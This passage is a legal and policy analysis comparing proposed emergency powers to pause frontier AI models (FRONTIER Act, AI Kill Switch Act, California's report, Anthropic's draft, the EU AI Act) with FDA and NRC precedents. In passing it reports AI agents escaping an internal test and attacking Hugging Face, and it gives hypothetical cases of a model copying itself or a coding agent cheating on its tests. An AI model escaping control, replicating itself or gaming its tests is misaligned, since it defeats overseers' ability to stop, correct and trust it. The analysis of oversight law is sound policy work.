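| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | Secretary of Commerce | Yes | Adequate evidence at an agency hearing; later, a court asks whether the order was arbitrary | After 45 days, or 90 for a renewable final order; sooner if the developer meets the stated conditions |
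| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Yes | None stated | No expiry date |
| California report | "Credible reason" to see an imminent catastrophic threat | The state | Yes, pending judicial review | For the legislature to settle | For the legislature to settle |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce's case that the model poses a catastrophic risk | Federal court | No | The court decides every question without deference | On the terms of the court's order |
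| EU AI Act, Article 79 | The system is risky and breaks the act, and its operator has not fixed it in time | National authority | Yes | National courts, and the European Commission if someone objects | When the authority or a reviewer ends it |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission finds a restriction necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Yes | EU courts | No fixed term |

### The FRONTIER Act

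Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers the development, release and internal use of a frontier model by its developer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

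The bill sets a lower bar than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. It defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the harm is distant. A mine inspector, by contrast, must expect a problem to cause death or serious injury before anyone could fix it. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years could arguably meet the bill's definition today.

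The bill also doesn't settle whether a model's help counts as dangerous when other models would give the same help, the question that divided Anthropic and the government in June. One clause covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic's argument. But another excludes information only if people can find it somewhere other than a foundation model, which seems to defeat that argument.

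The Secretary can act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, and it binds the developer as soon as the Secretary serves it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order. If there is no time, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

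This closely follows the NRC's model, including the phrase "adequate evidence". The 30-day deadline is an improvement on the NRC's quick challenge, which took 115 days in Joseph Shea's case. In other ways the bill gives the recipient less protection. It doesn't define adequate evidence, so a developer would have to hope that reviewers adopted the NRC's definition. The Secretary, who issues the order, may also choose the hearing officer and makes the final determination, whereas the NRC's boards are separate from the staff who defend the order.

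A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To extend the pause, the Secretary must make written findings and issue a final order. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. The developer can go to court only after the final order is issued, when it can ask the federal district court in Washington to set the order aside as arbitrary or capricious. This is the same deferential kind of review that Vanda got for its clinical hold.

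If the Commerce Department had used this power for its 18-day stop of Fable, Anthropic could have asked for a hearing on the first day, but the department would have had until day 30 to rule. Anthropic could not have challenged the provisional order in court, because the bill allows court challenges only after a final order. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was in June. The order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and a hearing would have given the company the evidence behind it.

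The bill is most careful about how a pause ends. If a repair could remove the danger, the order must describe it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions or the danger has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Airlines with grounded 737 MAXs waited more than 18 months for terms this definite. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against much the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A similar rule might have prevented the Interior Department's second drilling moratorium.

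Section 8 does not require the Secretary to weigh the cost of a pause, though it allows narrow orders that cover only certain users or uses. A narrow order can cost far less. Suppose a model is worth $30 million a day to its users, so a full 45-day suspension costs $1.35 billion. If the model could cause $1 billion of damage in that time, roughly the bill's minimum, a full suspension would cost more than it saved even if the damage were otherwise certain. Blocking the riskiest 2% of use would cost about $27 million. If that removed the danger, it would be worthwhile once the chance of the damage exceeded 2.7%.

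The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is plainly meant to prevent a repeat of June, but the protection depends on the reason officials give. If they cite Chinese access to a model, or a danger short of a catastrophe, they could still try to use the export rules.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the sponsors' earlier version, in which a state or federal attorney general would ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous. The July bill replaced this judge-first design with emergency orders. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for new language on containing models and for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment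 language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). In November, an updated version added an Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

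The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred". If officials learned that a model was about to attack the power grid, they would have to wait for the attack or find that another covered incident had already happened.

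An earlier incident might not be hard to find. The bill's list of incidents includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage, and also any case where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, that covers a coding agent that cheats on its tests while working for a customer. The requirement therefore delays action against a foreseeable disaster, yet a trivial incident can satisfy it. The bill addresses the problem of trivial incidents mainly by requiring the Secretary's response to be proportionate.

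The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so the sponsors may have excluded the case that prompted them to act. The government could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would probably argue that the term covers the escape.

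A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force during the review. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order has no expiry date, and the Secretary need not set any conditions for restarting.

The bill's procedure is closest to the NRC's, because an order takes effect before it is reviewed, but the bill sets no standard of evidence like the NRC's. A shutdown could also last as long as a clinical hold, without the FDA's duty to answer a complete response within 30 days. The bill does require the company to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help anyone later assess whether the order was right.

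The bill's other half requires companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, imposes no such duty. In 2025, a California State Assembly committee analysis described the shutdown provision in an earlier version of SB 53 as only a disclosure requirement, and contrasted it with SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before. The new duty addresses the lack of a technical means to stop agents, which was the gap Perez found most often in incidents involving them.

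An opinion article in CyberScoop calls the required switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers would eventually find. That seems overstated, since the company would keep the switch and carry out the order itself. Companies can already turn off the models they host, as Anthropic showed in June. But attackers would have reason to target a fast way to disconnect every customer at once, and the damage would grow as hospitals and utilities come to depend on the model. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents an extreme version of this concern. The bill partly addresses the concern by requiring the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

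The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises a different objection, that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. After the June directive this concern was hardly theoretical, and the bill contains little to allay it.

### California's "credible reason"

California's report would let the state act when it has a "credible reason" to see an imminent catastrophic threat. The order would remain in force while a court reviewed it. NRC orders follow the same sequence, but an agency panel reviews them and the trigger is probably higher. "Credible" suggests that the state would need a believable source but wouldn't have to find the danger likely. An engineer's account of a model copying itself, supported by one log file, might well be enough. That standard of proof looks like reasonable suspicion.

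A low trigger can make sense when the possible harm is enormous, as the threshold rule shows, but it is also the part of the plan most open to a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a pause based on reasonable suspicion alone, so the state would have to rely on the size of the threat and on giving the company a quick hearing before a judge. A time limit for the court would help the state's case.

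*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the rest of the report. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as well as verified plans for shutting their models down. A separate power would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If the legislature required companies to pass the tests before releasing a model, that part of the plan would follow the FDA's approach, with the emergency order as a backstop.

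According to Bureau of AI, the governor-elect plans to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. Bureau of AI mainly objects that neither California nor Congress has specified what evidence would show an emergency. It raises the same objection to the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outlined on November 19. Their outline would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but that phrase, like those in older safety laws, does not specify how sure an official must be.

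Federal law could also undercut California's plan. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. It doesn't list emergency shutdowns, so California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the tests and reports it would use to decide when to do so. The November update reportedly adds a federal floor for state laws. If that means states can go further, the conflict would be smaller.

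### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model poses a risk. It could not rely on an independent evaluator's finding alone. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The developer could carry on until the court ruled.

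This is a strong form of the judge-first model. The judge in Vanda could defer to the FDA on the science, but under Anthropic's draft a judge with no technical staff would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. That may be manageable when a company plans to release a model next month and everyone has time to prepare. It would be much harder with agents already loose on the internet, because the evidence might change while the court was hearing the case.

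Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it reads as though Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objects that it requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it running. A judge could hardly ignore the second harm, since the government's whole case would be about it, and this partly answers Calvin's objection. But the ordinary injunction test weighs hardship on both sides, and it is hard to see a good reason for the statute to name only one.

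The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it can enforce them against everyone. He is obviously partly right. But a company that had just lost its main product and had hardly any way to sue had good reason to want a judge involved. Justice Jackson, who had no commercial stake, raised much the same worry in *Ewing*.

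The draft's other provisions make the court requirement harder to defend. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says they would therefore compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which Calvin says probably makes a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Hashim does credit the draft with better company security provisions than the FRONTIER Act, and with ways to handle containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

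After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He was vaguer about the other problems, including the court procedure, suggesting only that future policy proposals would deal with some of them.

### The EU's provisional measures

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the act, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority imposes provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market. Other EU countries and the European Commission then have three months to object,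 or 30 days if the case involves a practice the act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

So in Europe a "provisional" measure comes fairly late, after an investigation, a finding and a missed deadline. Like an NRC order, it binds before a court reviews it, but the authority will usually have better evidence than the NRC needs. Article 82 separately covers high-risk systems that comply with the act but are still dangerous. Neither article is well suited to an emergency that unfolds in hours. Italy stopped ChatGPT and DeepSeek much faster under privacy law.

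Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any resulting commitments binding.

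Oddly, the article sets a stricter condition for milder measures. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restricting or recalling a model does not repeat that condition. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for the harsher step, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

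Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the act's duties for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, but left the dates of Articles 79 and 93 unchanged. Any such delay still weakens Article 79 until those duties apply, because an authority cannot find that a system breaks a duty that has not taken effect. One of the high-risk duties, which Perez discusses, requires that people be able to halt a system with a "stop" button or something similar.

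### Speech and unclear triggers

A pause on a language model also stops people from asking questions and reading answers, so it raises a speech problem that pauses on drug trials and reactors don't. The libertarian Cato Institute examined how the draft legislation behind the FRONTIER Act might affect speech, a subject it thought especially important after the June directive. Another Cato commentary argued that the same episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a proper framework, which shows that critics of the directive can still want a statute.

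US courts are especially suspicious of officials who stop speech before a judge has considered it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly, carry the burden of proof there, and hold up the film only briefly in the meantime. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. If they are, and if the same rule applied, Anthropic's draft would easily pass and the FRONTIER Act might not. While a provisional order is in force, the July text lets a court hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. This probably does not cover a claim that a particular order suppresses speech, so a developer making that claim could wait 45 days.

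The free speech objection has more force against an order that stops a model because of what it tells people about viruses, since that order restricts information, some of which is already in library books. It has less force against an order that stops an agent from breaking into computers, because a break-in is conduct, and using a chatbot to commit it does not make it protected speech. Narrow orders of the kind the FRONTIER Act allows would also weaken the objection, because they could leave most lawful questions and answers alone.

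Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. They acknowledge the public alarm, citing a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity and half wanted a pause in development.

This criticism is fair of California's report and even more so of the SAFE AI Act outline. The two House bills do better on the first two points, because each names an official and the actions that official may order. The third point still applies to both. One bill defines imminence without reference to when the harm will happen, and the other treats a cheating coding agent and a fatal accident as the same kind of event.

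### What a clinical hold needs

A clinical hold relies on the sponsor's filing, the trial protocol in it and the FDA's 30-day deadline. AI law has weaker versions of some of these.

Published reports are the closest equivalent to a filing. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new frontier models when they release them. The FRONTIER Act would impose similar duties nationwide and create a public register of large developers. A developer could still publish its report on the day of release, and no official would have to read it beforehand. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 expressly avoids authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

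In practice, the federal government has been reviewing models before release. In July it was close to finishing a voluntary framework for these reviews, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, which also reported doubts about whether the framework was truly voluntary. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and pointing out that the government had not published it. The framework is the closest thing American AI law has to the FDA's process. But while it is unpublished, an AI company subject to it may be unable to look up the grounds for a hold and the time limits that apply, as a drug company can.

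A clinical protocol specifies the dose, the patients and when the doctors must stop. AI companies' safety frameworks partly serve the same purpose, by setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and describing what the company will do if a model reaches them. But a framework covers every model a company makes, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. An official could point out that a test for help with biological weapons is missing, much as the FDA told Vanda which dog study it needed, but would find it much harder to say whether the tests as a whole were complete.

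None of these proposals sets a deadline by which a regulator must review a new model or let it proceed. That omission may matter more than the wording of the legal standard for a pause, since the FDA puts new filings on hold far more often than it halts running trials, even though the legal grounds are the same. An AI pause power with neither a filing requirement nor a deadline would probably go largely unused, as the emergency power over pesticides has.

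A pause for missing information is therefore the hardest part of the FDA's approach to transfer to AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the government demand an extra assessment from the largest developers at any time. If a company refused, the government could seek an injunction to make it comply and a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company with a model worth $30 million a day might be able to afford that penalty for a while. To pause the model, the Secretary would still have to identify an imminent catastrophic risk, even though the company had withheld the information that might reveal one.

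Unlike a drug sponsor, an AI company needs no federal permission to sell access to a model, so it probably has a stronger due process claim than Vanda did and a stronger case for seeing real evidence before an official closes its business. Congress could change that by requiring a licence.

### What an NRC order needs

A nuclear licence sets out what the operator may do, so the NRC's staff can often cite a rule that the operator has broken. AI developers in the United States have no licence, but the FRONTIER Act would require them to comply with their own published frameworks. Officials could then cite a breach of the framework, though the developer would write much of it. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. Officials would not need a violation to use Section 8, so it avoids the problem that the NRC's boards created by asking for one.

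The NRC also stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They work for the government and can enter a control room unannounced, so they can discover problems such as operators sleeping on duty. No American law places comparable inspectors inside AI companies. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading laboratories. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, and that OpenAI committed to it. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is likely to be after the evaluators find a problem.

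The FRONTIER Act would come closest to creating real inspectors. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The verifiers would be private organisations that may lose work if they alarm their clients. To counter this, the bill would require them to be independent of the industry and revoke their licences if they approve models that turn out to be inadequately protected.

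California has begun to take a similar approach. The governor recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The proposal in the November report would make independent oversight mandatory.

The verifier requirement in the FRONTIER Act applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary could pause a smaller company's frontier model, but there would be no verifier inside the company to raise the alarm, so the government would depend on incident reports, as the FDA does once a trial is running. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, and requires faster reporting when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows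 15 days. The FDA allows the same period for reporting many drug reactions, but an AI model, unlike a drug, might try to move to another computer while the developer prepares the report.

Both older regimes also assume that an order stops the activity. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A stranger with an old copy could keep using it, as could a company abroad that ignored the order. Other countries' models would also be difficult to stop. Britain's government rejected calls for its own kill switch in September (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super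 intelligences*).

Several parts of the older regimes need no filing, licence or inspector, so any AI pause law could adopt them. It could require written reasons, put the burden of proof on the government at a prompt hearing, and end the order on a fixed date unless someone renews it. It could also require the regulator to tell the company the conditions for returning the model to service, as Italy's privacy authority did within two weeks of stopping ChatGPT. And it could let whoever reviews the order consider tests done afterwards, as the UK Supreme Court did in Chevron's case. Later tests may be especially useful for AI, because testers can run a suspended model again in a closed laboratory and check whether it does what the officials feared.
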